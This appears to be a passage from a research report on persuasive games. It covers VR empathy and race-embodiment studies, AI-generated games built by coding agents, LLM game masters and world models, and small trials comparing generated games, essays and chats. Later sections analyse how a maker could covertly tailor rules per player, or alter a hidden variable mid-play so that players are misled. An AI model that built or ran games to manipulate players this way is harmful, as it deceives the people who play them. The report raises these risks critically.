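Attitudes worsened in both groups, within two weeks among readers and more slowly among headset users. The gap was widest at two weeks, at about 0.45 standard deviations, and had halved by week eight. The researchers found a reliable difference between the groups over the whole period. But they did not measure attitudes before the experience, so they can't tell whether the headset improved anyone's opinion or only slowed a decline.

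### A virtual body of another race

Headsets can also give people a different virtual body, which a page can't. In the best-known experiments, White participants get a Black one. Researchers then usually give them an implicit association test, which times how fast people sort faces and words. People score higher for bias if they sort faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share one with unpleasant words.

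Early results were encouraging. In a study of 60 women, Peck and others gave some a dark-skinned virtual body and others a light-skinned or purple one. Only the dark-skinned body lowered bias. In *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016) had White women follow a virtual tai chi lesson in a Black or a White body. Those with the Black body showed less implicit bias at least a week later, even after a single session. Such a lasting effect would be unusual. When researchers followed up nine other quick ways of reducing implicit bias, none still worked several hours to several days later.

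Other experiments have not matched these results. In *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias* (2017), 32 White women strongly felt that the virtual body was theirs, whatever its colour, but having a Black body did not change their scores on the test. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Groom and others found the opposite of the early results. Among 98 people in a virtual job interview, those with a Black body showed more implicit bias than those with a White one.

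In *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias*, Banakou, Beacco and colleagues (2020) tested whether a stressful scene changes the effect of having a virtual body of another race. They gave 92 White women either a Black or a White virtual body and placed them in a virtual crowd that was friendly, neutral or hostile. Implicit racial bias was lower among women given a Black body than among those given a White one after the friendly and neutral crowds, but higher after the hostile crowd. The women's stated attitudes to Black people did not differ reliably between the groups.

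This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a headset to show what racism is like, because such a scene has to include hostility, and having a Black virtual body increased bias when the scene was hostile. One explanation the researchers offer is that a hostile scene weakens people's bond with the virtual body. A simpler possibility is that people came to associate being Black with a bad experience.

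*Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* (2023) supports the idea that the setting matters, because it replicated the original reduction in bias in a neutral scene with no story. Nikolaou and her co-authors pooled nine samples (411 people) that compared taking the view of someone from another group with taking the view of someone from one's own. The average effect, after they removed two outlying samples, was g = 0.54 (0.28 to 0.81) in favour of the other group's view. One of the removed samples was from the study with the friendly crowd. In the other, men given a woman's body showed more gender bias afterwards than men given a man's.

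These experiments don't show that a headset persuades more than a screen or a page, because nearly everyone in them wore one. When Nikolaou and her co-authors compared headsets with other media, the headsets' advantage was no larger for scenes that gave users a virtual body than for scenes that didn't (p = .80). We also can't tell from a faster response to paired words whom someone would hire or vote for.

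### Novelty, small samples and fading effects

Many participants in these trials are trying a headset for the first time, and some of their excitement about the new device may carry over to the cause being promoted. Nikolaou points out that researchers often compare a medium people have known for decades with one they may never have used, and rarely measure how familiar each person is with headsets. Some of virtual reality's apparent advantage may therefore disappear as headsets become ordinary.

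Novelty can also work against the message. First-time users may spend the first few minutes looking around, or face the wrong way at a crucial moment. In the first trial by Herrera and colleagues, headset users reported more empathy than readers immediately afterwards, but in the second they didn't. The team suspects that the second group, mostly first-time users, paid attention to the equipment instead of the story. Researchers could test whether novelty helps or hurts persuasion more by first giving some participants several sessions with unrelated scenes.

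Small samples make the effects of immersive equipment look larger than they are. *System Immersion and Primary User Outcomes in Virtual Reality* (2026) lists 45 studies that compared more and less immersive equipment, with a median effect of g = 0.79. But 26 of the studies mainly measured presence or immersion, so the median is not an estimate of persuasion. Half of the studies had 64 participants or fewer, and the larger studies tended to report smaller effects.

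A trial that splits 64 people into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7. The same chance of detecting Nikolaou's average of 0.21 would require about 710 people. As with the refugee games, significant results from small trials are therefore likely to exaggerate the effect. Egger's test gave no sign of missing studies in Nikolaou's data, but with only 24 samples it could easily fail to detect them.

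Participants are also mostly students. Canet and Marin-Garcia found an average effect of 0.42 among those aged 18 to 25, but 0.29 in studies of the general public, which was not statistically significant. With only nine such studies, the true difference could be small, but a campaign usually has to reach people who aren't students.

Lasting effects are harder to judge, because Canet and Marin-Garcia included only results collected straight after the experience. The few studies with a follow-up have conflicting results. Herrera and colleagues report that people who cut down the virtual tree kept their environmental intentions for a week, while the effect of a video or a description faded. In later experiments, people who were given the virtual body of a cow or a coral at first felt closer to nature than people who watched a video, but that advantage had faded a week later.

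### What a simulated life leaves out

A headset scene may also persuade people of something false. Herrera and colleagues acknowledge that their 15-minute scene could not reproduce hunger or desperation. Its users knew they would soon take off the headset and go home. A user might conclude that homelessness is a series of frightening incidents, and overlook the months of boredom, paperwork and waiting.

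Simulating a disability can mislead people about it. In an experiment that Herrera and colleagues describe, people who were blindfolded to simulate blindness felt more concern for blind people but also came away with misinformation and stronger stereotypes. One likely reason is that a blindfold imitates only the first few minutes of blindness, so sighted people feel helpless without learning how well someone can live after years of practice. A virtual reality simulation could create the same false impression more vividly.

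The scene's designers also decide which people the user meets. On the night bus in the homelessness scene, a man comes unpleasantly close to the user. On a scale from 0 (ape) to 100 (human), headset users later rated homeless people as slightly less "evolved" than screen users did (88.5 against 92.2). The difference could be due to chance (p = .079). If it is real, the researchers suspect that the harassment on the bus caused it, because it feels more threatening when it seems to happen within arm's reach. Such harassment does happen on night buses, so the scene could be accurate in every detail and still mislead users about what most homeless people are like.

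A virtual simulation may improve attitudes more when it is paired with a written exercise. Kalyanaraman and others gave 112 people a simulation of schizophrenia, a written exercise in empathy, both, or neither. Nikolaou reports that people who had only the simulation wanted more distance from people with the condition, while those who did both had the most positive attitudes. The writing may have helped them see the person behind the frightening symptoms, which were all the simulation showed.

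## What interactive experiences can AI now build?

Teams of people built SPENT and the headset scene about losing a home. By late 2026, one person could type a request and get a playable game or a scene to explore. A coding agent can write a program that contains the game's rules, a language model can act as game master and make up what happens each turn, or a world model can draw a scene that changes as the user moves through it. The method affects how well the maker can control the lesson and what an outsider would have to examine to identify that lesson.

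### A coding agent writes the rules

A coding agent is a language model that can create files, run them and correct its own mistakes. When a user describes a game, the agent works out the rules, writes the program, tests it and returns a playable game. If the user asks for changes, the agent edits the code. The finished game can run without any AI.

The maker of an AI-generated game has firm control over its rules. Suppose a campaigner asks an agent for a city game about the effects of high taxes. The agent has to choose a value for e, the hidden number that sets how readily taxpayers leave. It writes that value on one line of the program, and the campaigner can reverse the game's lesson by asking for a different value.

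In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes making four browser games without looking at the code, and says he enjoyed playing them. For the smallest, Tree Appreciator, he asked in a single prompt for two computer-generated trees and a fun, beautiful game about appreciating their differences. Claude, Anthropic's model, produced a spot-the-difference puzzle with three differences to find and a "herbarium" where players collect the trees they complete.

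Willison mentioned neither the number of differences nor the herbarium in his prompt. In a persuasive game, details like these could be part of the argument. Someone who requests a game about rent with a one-sentence prompt leaves the agent to choose the wages, the rent and the odds of eviction. The agent may pick realistic figures, or just figures that make the game exciting.

Battle Drones, a strategy game about rival armies of drones, took much longer. In *Battle Drones* (2026), Willison describes 12 major versions and 321 saved changes to the code. The first version, in July, looked like a strategy game but wasn't fun. In October, Willison switched to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and eventually told it to "Make it a LOT more fun", which worked. Willison reviewed almost none of the code and didn't notice which software framework the agent was using until several versions in.

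A maker who works this way could easily miss a change to e. Will Wright exaggerated effects in SimCity so that players would notice them, and an agent asked to make a game more fun might do the same. Even a small change to e can reverse the lesson, and the maker would then spread a claim about taxes that nobody had decided to make.

Willison is an experienced programmer judging his own games, although he met several people at a conference who reported similar successes. He found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worse at making games fun and expected OpenAI to catch up by the end of the year. The company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a November headline on the Japanese news site らぼまる. Willison was aiming for fun, so his games are evidence that agents can make enjoyable rules, but they don't show whether agents can make rules that argue for something.

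Outsiders can inspect this kind of game more easily than the others. A browser game usually sends its program to the player's computer, although the code may be compressed and hard to read. An inspector with a copy could look for e in the code, or run the city at every tax rate and plot the revenue. Someone still has to do these checks, and the game's maker may not have done them.

### Playground brings this to a wider public

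Google launched Playground on 7 October 2026. *Introducing Playground* (Karimzadehgan, 2026) calls it an experimental gaming platform. Users describe an idea, an art style and the mechanics, and Playground turns them into a playable demo, according to *Google's latest experiment lets you build games with just an idea* (Gangwar, 2026). *Google Labs announces 'Playground' for prompt-based game creation* (Li, 2026) reports that Playground combines Google's Gemini, Nano Banana and Lyria models with a "custom harness", software that coordinates the models' work.

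Users can change the rules as well as the pictures. Silva's *Google announces Playground AI for prompt-based game creation* describes a follow-up prompt that adds a double jump so players can reach higher platforms. A user could presumably ask for higher rents in the same way. Creators can keep a game private, send friends a link or publish it in a gallery. Adults in the United States can play the games, but whether they can create them depends on their Google One membership.

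A private link is convenient for sharing a game with friends, but it would also let a campaigner send one to a chosen group without critics seeing it. Being able to inspect the game's code is of little use to people who don't know the game exists.

### A language model runs the game

In the second method, a language model writes the consequences of the player's actions during play. After each action, a program sends the model the maker's instructions, the story so far and what the player just did. The program adds the model's reply to the story, and the player responds. AI Dungeon made this format popular in 2019, and *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* used a text game of this kind.

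A player can therefore try things the maker never thought of. When the car breaks down in SPENT, the player chooses from the options on the screen. With a game master, the player could ask a cousin to repair the car, or organise the neighbours to demand lower rents. SPENT offers almost no political remedies, a problem this might solve. But the model has to generate the outcome of the rent campaign on the spot.

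Part of the game's argument comes from the maker's instructions, such as "show that hard work does not guarantee a secure home". The rest comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Nobody can read these as a list of rules, so the maker has less control over the argument. A model trained to be helpful may let a persistent player persuade the landlord every time, which would ruin a game about how hard it is to escape poverty. This concern is based on how such games work, not on measured failure rates.

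The maker can regain some control by combining ordinary code with a language model. The code could track the player's money and calculate the odds of eviction, while the model plays the landlord and describes events. The claim about eviction would then again be in code that someone can read, although the model would still improvise the landlord's excuses.

Inspecting a pure game master is harder. The maker usually keeps the instructions on a server, and each player sees only one version of the story. Even an inspector who has the instructions can't work out from them how often a strike will succeed, and would have to play repeatedly to find out. If the strike succeeds in 20 of 100 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. To reliably tell apart two game masters with success rates of 10% and 20%, an inspector would have to play about 200 games with each.

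Another AI model could play those games, so their number needn't be an obstacle. A bigger problem is that the results apply only to the model the inspector tested. If the company behind the game switches models the following week, the odds may change even with the same instructions.

### A world model draws the scene

A world model starts from a written description or a picture. Each time the user presses a key, for example to move forward, the model predicts the next image. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's Genie 3 built each frame from the previous frames and the user's last action, with no explicit 3D model. It generated 24 frames a second.

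An ordinary game stores a door's position, while a world model has to keep predicting the door for it to stay in place. Genie 3 could draw on details from up to a minute earlier, according to The Decoder. Older systems lost them much sooner. Willison (2024) tried Oasis, a model that imitated the game Minecraft, and found that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground made it generate a new world.

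Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. On 18 November, it opened the model to eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Developers can also build the model into their own software through the Gemini API, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*.

Users can alter a Genie 4 world while they are in it, for instance by typing a request for rain or a new character. The model generates sound, and characters can speak to the user. A Gemini model breaks a complex event into steps, tracks the scene as it unfolds and revises the steps if the user asks for something unexpected (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*).

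Sources differ on how long these worlds last. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, but Google DeepMind's page gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. Estimates for Genie 3 varied too. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* gave the duration of consistency as minutes, whereas TechSpot reported that the first release managed only a few seconds and a later version about a minute. It's safer to treat the longer figures as best cases.

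A Genie 4 session is much shorter than the 15-minute headset scene about homelessness. A minute is long enough to show a police officer knocking on the car window, but too short for a player to spend a month's wages and discover in the last week that the rent is due.

Unintended changes to a scene would also weaken an argument about consequences. Google DeepMind warns that details and objects can change over time, especially in longer sessions or after several complex requests. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of someone who walks around a castle and returns to find an extra tower. In a scene about debt, an unpaid bill could vanish from the kitchen table while the user looks out of the window. The bill could also be hard to read, because Genie 4 often produces legible text only when the words are in the original description.

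Games about politics face a further obstacle because strikes, elections and housing markets depend on many people reacting to one another. Google DeepMind lists interactions between several independent characters as an unsolved research problem. Genie 4 can probably show a convincing picket line for a minute, but it is unlikely to predict whether the employer would give in.

A Genie 4 scene's argument would come partly from the maker's requests and partly from the model's weights. If the maker asks only for a police officer to approach the car, the model determines whether the officer is kind or threatening. The maker can ask for a threatening officer, but can't set how often officers behave that way. The model is meant to produce a plausible sequence of events, which can still mislead people about what usually happens.

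An outsider with only a recording could see what happened to one user, but not what would have happened if that user had acted differently. The maker's requests and Gemini's planned steps would help. In a robotics demonstration, Gemini passes its plan to Genie 4 as text captions, so at least some of the direction is readable. Google also adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to all Genie 4 video and audio, which can help people identify a scene as AI-generated but not judge whether it is fair.

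In Google DeepMind's recordings of Genie 4, users steer with a keyboard and mouse. Results from headset trials therefore don't directly apply to it, however realistic its pictures are.

### An argument and a playable game are different products

Researchers were trying to generate games that express ideas long before language models could write games. In 2012, Treanor, Blackford and colleagues, including Ian Bogost, described Game-O-Matic, a tool meant to help journalists make small games about the news.

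The journalist drew a concept map, a diagram in which verbs connect nouns, such as "landlord evicts tenant" and "tenant pays landlord" (an invented example). For each verb, Game-O-Matic had small pieces of game mechanics that could represent it, which the researchers called micro-rhetorics. "Evicts" might become a rule that a tenant disappears when the landlord touches them. Nobody could win or lose with these pieces alone, so the program then applied what the researchers called recipes, which added missing parts such as goals.

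This second step can change the argument. If the player controls a tenant and wins by avoiding the landlord, the game portrays tenants as living in constant danger. If the player controls the landlord and wins by clearing the screen of tenants, the game treats eviction as an achievement. Both games are playable and match the map, but only the first would suit a journalist investigating bad landlords.

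A coding agent can use any mechanics it can program, not just a library of simple arcade pieces. However, Game-O-Matic's map made users state their claims one by one, and each verb led to a particular rule. Someone who asks an agent for a fun game about rent hasn't stated a claim. The agent could produce a platform game in which the player jumps over rent bills, which would explain as little about housing as Congo Jones does about logging.

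Before any coding, a careful maker could ask the agent to list the game's claims and the rule that represents each one. The maker would then correct the list.

### What generation costs

Good records exist for the cost of building a game. Rašić, in *Vibecode Benchmarks*, has had various models build the same few games in one go, and published the results with their source code. Anthropic's Opus models produced these three:

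| Game | Opus 5, July 2026 | Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | $24, 90 minutes | $11, 46 minutes |
| Block-building game like Minecraft | $19, 50 minutes | $14, 48 minutes |
| Real-time strategy game | $21, 40 minutes | $14, 47 minutes |

The total cost fell from $64 to $39 in two months. Some of the difference may be luck, since there was only one run of each game per model, and the strategy game took longer in September. A single volunteer could afford either price. *Dragon Quest's creator made a game with AI in 30 minutes* (Dean, 2026) reports a similar speed for Yuji Horii, though he is a veteran designer.

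These figures show that simple playable games are cheap to make, but it is only an inference that accurate or persuasive ones are too. The $14 doesn't cover the other work a charity would need to do to make a new SPENT, which includes finding out what rent and childcare cost, asking people who have been poor whether the choices are realistic, and watching players to see what they learn.

### Testing many versions

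Once a game exists, making a new version can take almost no effort. A maker can change e in seconds, or ask an agent to replace a factory worker with a nurse. Rašić's benchmarks and Willison's successive versions show that such variants can be built.

Software can also do some of the testing. Battle Drones has a mode in which computer-controlled armies fight each other, and another in which two language models play. A campaigner could have a thousand simulated mayors try different tax rates, and discard any version of the game in which the hospital stays open too often. These tests would show what happens to a player under the rules, but not what a human player would believe afterwards.

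Measuring how a game affects people's beliefs takes many human players. If two versions differ in their effect on attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,570 players of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing 20 versions at that size would take 31,400 players, and the top version's lead might still be partly due to luck. Rapid testing of persuasive versions is therefore an inferred possibility, and it is more realistic for a platform with millions of users than for a local charity. A campaign could instead count how many people finish each version, but the version people finish most often may be the most fun rather than the most persuasive.

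### Tailoring the game to a person

Playground and Genie 4 show that users can get different rules or scenes by asking for them. We infer that someone will use personal information to choose rules and scenes for other people, which seems to require no further technical advance. A program could insert a player's job, town and worries into the request before an agent builds the game.

Tailored scenes might raise familiar concerns about advertising. A renter could see a city where families struggle with housing costs, while a shopkeeper sees one where shops are losing customers. If both scenes use the same value of e, both players still get the same claim about taxes.

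A campaign could also tailor a game's rules to each player while keeping the on-screen text the same. A renter might get a version in which taxes fund the hospital, and a shopkeeper one in which taxes ruin the city. A journalist who reviewed one version would not learn how the other worked. The players might discover the difference if they compared results, but they would need a reason to do so.

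### Changing the rules during play

All games react to players in some way. The music in Battle Drones becomes more intense when fighting breaks out, and Gemini revises its plan for a Genie 4 scene when a user intervenes. In both cases, the adaptation serves the game or the user's request. Neither example shows adaptation being used to move a particular player towards a political conclusion, so that possibility is an inference.

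In the tax game, for example, a player who sets the tax rate at 10% gets revenue of 9.4 when e is 0.625. Doubling the rate should raise revenue to 17.5, but the program could increase e to 3 at that moment, so that revenue falls to 8, and restore e when the player returns to 10%. The player would see higher taxes reduce revenue each time they repeated the test, so even a patient player who tries a range of rates would be misled.

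In a coded game, an inspector could find the instruction that changes the variable e, but an AI game master wouldn't need such an instruction. If the maker has told it to convince players that high taxes do harm, it could invent a new disaster every time a player finds a way around the last one.

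## Do generated games persuade better than generated essays or chats?

Only one published trial appears to have compared a generated game with both a generated essay and a generated chat. The chat was the most persuasive and the game did no better than the essay, but the trial was very small and its game didn't use rules to persuade. A few larger trials have tested related formats, such as stories that people write with an AI about their own lives, but none compared a game with an essay.

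### The same facts in three formats

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* analysed data from 43 of the 45 people recruited through university advertisements and word of mouth, mostly aged 18 to 34. Each participant learned about either recycling or public transport. The researchers wrote five arguments for each topic and paired each argument with a fact, such as that recycling a ton of paper saves about 17 trees. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then presented all five arguments as an essay (14 people), a chat (14) or a text game (15).

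In the transport game, the player is Alex, who has six days to win over a city before a council vote. Each turn, the player picks one of three actions or types a different one. In both the chat and the game, a second model checked after every reply which facts had come up. Participants could end the session only after seeing all five facts.

They then said whether the topic had become more or less important to them, or neither, and answered similar questions about their intentions and their belief that recycling or public transport works. A day later, they took a quiz on the five facts.

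| Outcome | Essay | Chat | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic feels more important | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Stronger belief that the behaviour works | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| Stronger intention to act | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Arguments were convincing (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 4.08 | 3.38 |
| Felt they had learned something (1 to 5) | 4.07 | 4.29 | 3.30 |
| Quiz score a day later (out of 5) | 2.07 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

On importance, the chat did statistically significantly better than both the essay (p = .012) and the game (p = .002). The formats did not differ reliably on belief or intention. The game did worse than the essay on importance, but this difference rests on only two players and four readers who reported an increase. The true difference could be anywhere from about 44 percentage points in the essay's favour to 16 in the game's.

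Players felt they had learned less than readers did, but they scored higher on the quiz. The differences in scores were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. If they are real, repetition could be one reason. In the researchers' sample of play, Alex reads that public transport can halve a person's transport emissions, and a character repeats the point on the next turn.

Seven players raised concerns about realism, compared with four chat users and no essay readers. One player complained that the results of each choice felt "positive and smooth which is a little unrealistic". This fits the worry that a model trained to be helpful will let players succeed too easily. The researchers suspect that the unrealistic results made the game less credible, and players did trust the information slightly less than the other groups did.

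### Why the game was a weak test of games

The researchers instructed the model to include every fact whatever the player chose, so the case for recycling and public transport came from what the characters said, not from the game's rules. In the sample, when Alex stops campaigning and picks up litter instead, a volunteer still whispers that public transport could cut the city's emissions in half. Alex could make the opposite choice on every turn and hear the same five facts, whereas a player of September 12th learns from what the missiles do.

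The chat's instructions also put more emphasis on persuasion. The researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive, address the user's concerns and answer scepticism with a counterargument. They also told the model that planned the game's plot to persuade, but they told the model that ran the game only to keep the story immersive and work in the facts. The game might have done better if the model running it had been told to answer players' objections.

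The average game lasted 13 minutes and the average chat just under 10, while essay readers had to stay for a few minutes at most. Players received about 1,890 words from the model, three and a half times as many as chat users, and typed 41 words, compared with 151 for chat users. The amount of reading may explain some of the game's poor ratings.

Participants judged for themselves whether they had changed. They rated the topic's importance before the session but not afterwards, so someone could report an increase even if a second rating would have been no higher. People who had just had a friendly conversation may also have been more willing to say that it had affected them.

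Most participants already agreed with the message. Those assigned to recycling rated its importance at 3.95 out of 5 beforehand, and most already recycled often. Several people said the session had just "reinforced the idea". We therefore can't tell from this trial which format would work best on someone who thinks recycling is a waste of time.

### How many people a comparison needs

Researchers can estimate in advance how many people they need to compare the averages of two equal groups:

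n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Because d is squared, halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed.

With 14 people per group, the smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect is:

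d = √(15.7 / 14) ≈ 1.06

Human-made health games had an average effect of 0.30 on attitudes after a single session, mostly compared with no intervention. The usual threshold for a large effect is 0.8. A study needs about 174 people per group to detect an effect of 0.30. The difference between a game and an essay on the same subject is probably smaller, and detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 393 people per group.

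A trial this small could easily miss a useful difference in quiz scores. If the standard deviation within each group were 1.3 points (an invented figure), the game's 0.53-point lead over the essay would be about 0.41 standard deviations, and the researchers would have needed about 95 people in each group to detect it reliably.

### Stories about the user's own life

The largest trials of anything close to a generated game had nearly 2,000 participants in total. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a program that helps people write a story about their own life in a possible future. The user first answers questions about their circumstances. The program then writes an opening event, predicts how it would affect the user and plans a plot. As the user continues the story, the program suggests the next few words at every pause, which the user can accept or ignore.

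The first trial had 1,007 people in three groups. One group spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to training grants. Another read an expert-written story about a new therapy curing a girl's cancer. The third used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second trial, with 894 people, had the same design but concerned a cyberattack on satellites.

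The effects of the personal story, in standard deviations, were:

| Topic and outcome | Against the expert-written story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: feels close to own life | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy support | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security: feels close to own life | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy support | 0.54 | 0.67 |

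The program made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but it changed policy support much more for satellites. One explanation is that fewer people had firm views about satellite security. In the science trial, the program raised support relative to the expert's story among people who knew little about the topic (0.32), while its effect on everyone else was close to zero. But the questionnaire also changed between the trials. Seven policy questions that left more room for high scores replaced the original two, so better measurement may explain part of the larger effect.

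Ashkinaze and colleagues also looked at why attitudes changed. The program's effect seemed to depend on whether the issue felt relevant to people's own lives, and absorption in the story ("transportation") seemed to add little. This is only weak evidence against transportation as the main explanation, because this part of the analysis relies on correlations.

These trials are big enough to detect modest effects, but we can't tell from them whether interaction helped. Readers of the expert's story wrote nothing, and that story was also about someone else and had a different plot. A fairer comparison would give some people a finished AI story about their own life to read.

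Moving people emotionally may not be enough to persuade them either. In a trial reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read AI-written letters set in 2050. The letters made them empathise more with people living then, but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

### Role play with a model in charge

In *A Day in Their Shoes*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a game much closer to one a campaigner might make. A hundred people in China spent a simulated day as a janitor, firefighter, police officer or caregiver. GPT-4o described each scene, suggested actions and made up the consequences of what the player did. One police officer had to choose between a child's birthday and staying on duty.

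Players understood most aspects of these jobs better after the game. But everyone in the trial played the game, so the improvement might have come from answering the same questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Players also reported a lot of empathy and closeness to the workers, but the researchers measured these only after the game. Some players said in interviews that the game had reinforced stereotypes.

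*A Generative AI Driven Interactive Narrative Serious Game for Stress Relief* (2026) compared people who had access to a game called Reverie for 14 days with people who received nothing. The Reverie group reported less stress. This result concerns wellbeing rather than opinions, and the researchers say future trials should compare Reverie with similar games that don't use AI.

Trials of AI role play can be much larger. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) had 968 people practise comforting an AI character in a role-playing game. It tested whether feedback from an AI coach improved their skill and did not try to change their views. But a trial of that size, split evenly between a game, a chat and an essay, could reliably detect an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations.

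Smaller studies point to problems with the games themselves. In *AI-Generated Interactive Fiction for Educational Use* (Rogosch and Schrader, 2026), 22 students each played one generated episode, with no comparison group. They rated the fit between the story and the teaching material lowest. A generated game that stops its story to deliver a fact may have the same weakness.

*Can Code Outlove Blood?* (2025) describes a headset scene about verbally abusive parents, with a language model playing family members. Participants mostly found its replies realistic, but some thought its characters were calmer than real people. One described the AI mother as a "more emotionally stable" version of their own. Like the smooth outcomes in the sustainability game, this suggests that models may soften conflict even in scenes meant to depict it. The evidence comes from only a handful of interviews, with no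 comparison group.

### Characters that talk back

Other trials have tested AI characters that talk to the user. These interactions are more like chats than games, because the user's choices don't affect a simulated world.

In *OceanChat* (Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes, 2025), 900 people either talked to an animated beluga whale, jellyfish or seahorse about threats to the ocean, read the animal's story, or read a short scientific text. Compared with readers of the scientific text, those who talked to the animal had stronger intentions to cut plastic use and picked more sustainable products in a mock shop, but they were not reliably more supportive of climate policy. The written story had no reliable advantage over the scientific text on any of these outcomes, which hints that the conversation mattered.

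However, the analysis adjusted for how much people liked and empathised with the animal, measured after the conversation. If talking to a whale works by creating empathy, this adjustment would hide part of the effect. It could also distort the comparison, because the people who end up liking a talking whale may differ from those who end up liking a written one.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, assigned 576 people to one of four talking avatars, a text chatbot with the same facts, or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga, a generic woman, and likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson. All four led people to choose more sustainable products in a mock shop than either comparison group. The avatars' advantage over the chatbot was almost the same as their advantage over no conversation, so the chatbot seems to have had little effect.

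Unlike the chatbot, the avatars had a face, a voice and spoken replies, any of which could have mattered. Only the whale improved environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. Two months later, people assigned to the whale still chose more sustainable products than the group with no conversation, but only half the participants returned, and some had had another session in between.

A character can also speak for a group, as in *GroupEnvoy* (2026), where an AI agent represented Chinese international students. Seven of nine people interviewed from the AI group said their attitudes had improved at least a little, compared with five of eight from the comparison group. These numbers are too small to show a difference. Some participants also said they saw the AI as fundamentally unlike a person, which limited how far their attitudes changed.

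### Meeting a future self

In *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), young adults chatted with a simulation of themselves at 60, with an aged photograph and invented memories. The trial had 344 participants and three comparison groups, which used a generic chatbot, filled in a questionnaire about their lives or did neither. People's sense of connection to their future self rose by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale after the simulation, 0.22 after the questionnaire and 0.06 after the generic chat. But the simulation didn't make people think more about the future consequences of their actions.

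A later experiment, also titled *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), compared text, voice and an animated face. All three strengthened the connection more than a neutral voice chatbot did, with no significant differences between them. But with 92 people in four groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.83 or more, so the formats may not be equally effective.

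*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most relevant to persuasion. The 192 participants, aged 18 to 28, each named two options they were actually torn between, such as law school and medical school. Some then talked to an AI version of themselves, 30 years older, who had taken one of the options. They moved towards that option more often than people who had only imagined their future with guidance.

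Some people met a future self for each of the two options they were considering, and their preferences shifted in both directions. Others also met a third future self, who had taken a path the AI suggested, and they were more likely than the comparison group to lean towards something new. A designer could therefore steer people by deciding which futures they meet, even if every character is equally convincing. But the comparison group had no AI, so we can't tell whether a one-sided essay would have worked just as well. The researchers also recorded only which way people were leaning, not what they went on to do.

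### AI characters in headsets

Headsets have had even less testing with generated characters. In *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (2024), people discussed health with either AI characters in a headset or text-based agents. Those in the headset felt more immersed and present. Characters of the opposite gender to the user showed some potential to encourage healthier snack choices, but this result compares headset characters with each other, so it doesn't show that the headset itself persuades.

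In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people each had several spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against views they already held, which is a harder test than telling students that recycling is good. Participants wore a headset for every conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot would have been less persuasive on a screen.

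## Who already uses games for political persuasion, and what limits them?

Political campaigns, armies, governments and extremist groups have released games for more than twenty years without waiting for trials to show that the games work. People made most of these games by hand. Sponsors have usually counted players but rarely measured whether anyone's opinion changed.

### Campaigns and an army

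In December 2003, Howard Dean's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination released the Howard Dean for Iowa Game, designed by Bogost and Frasca. Its purpose was to get supporters to volunteer before the Iowa caucuses, the first contest of the primaries. The player places supporters on a map of the state, then plays short rounds of waving signs, knocking on doors and handing out leaflets. Playing better brings in more supporters.

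The rules of the Howard Dean for Iowa Game are meant to persuade players that small acts of outreach add up. They contain nothing about health care or the Iraq war, so another candidate could have used the game after changing the name on the signs. Bogost later criticised it for being about campaigning instead of policy. About 100,000 people played it, and Dean finished third in Iowa. Neither fact is strong evidence of the game's effect, since many players were probably supporters already and nobody knows how Dean would have done without it.

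The US Army released America's Army, a free online shooting game, in July 2002 to interest young people in enlisting. Its rules depict military service in some detail. Players complete basic training before they fight, and those who want to be medics must pass a first-aid course. A player who shoots teammates can end up in a virtual cell in the military prison at Fort Leavenworth. When two teams fight, each sees itself as American soldiers and the other as the enemy, so nobody plays as an enemy of the United States.

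The rules of the US Army's game America's Army reward discipline and teamwork, but a player who dies only waits for the next round. Starting in 2006, the artist Joseph DeLappe protested by typing the names of Americans killed in Iraq into the game's chat. In 2008, the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the Army was using the game to reach children as young as 13.

Admirers of America's Army often cite weak evidence of its influence: a survey in which 30% of Americans aged 16 to 24 said the game had improved their opinion of the Army. People who already liked the Army were more likely to play, and people are poor judges of what changed their minds. The Army spent about $33 million on the game in its first decade and closed it in 2022.

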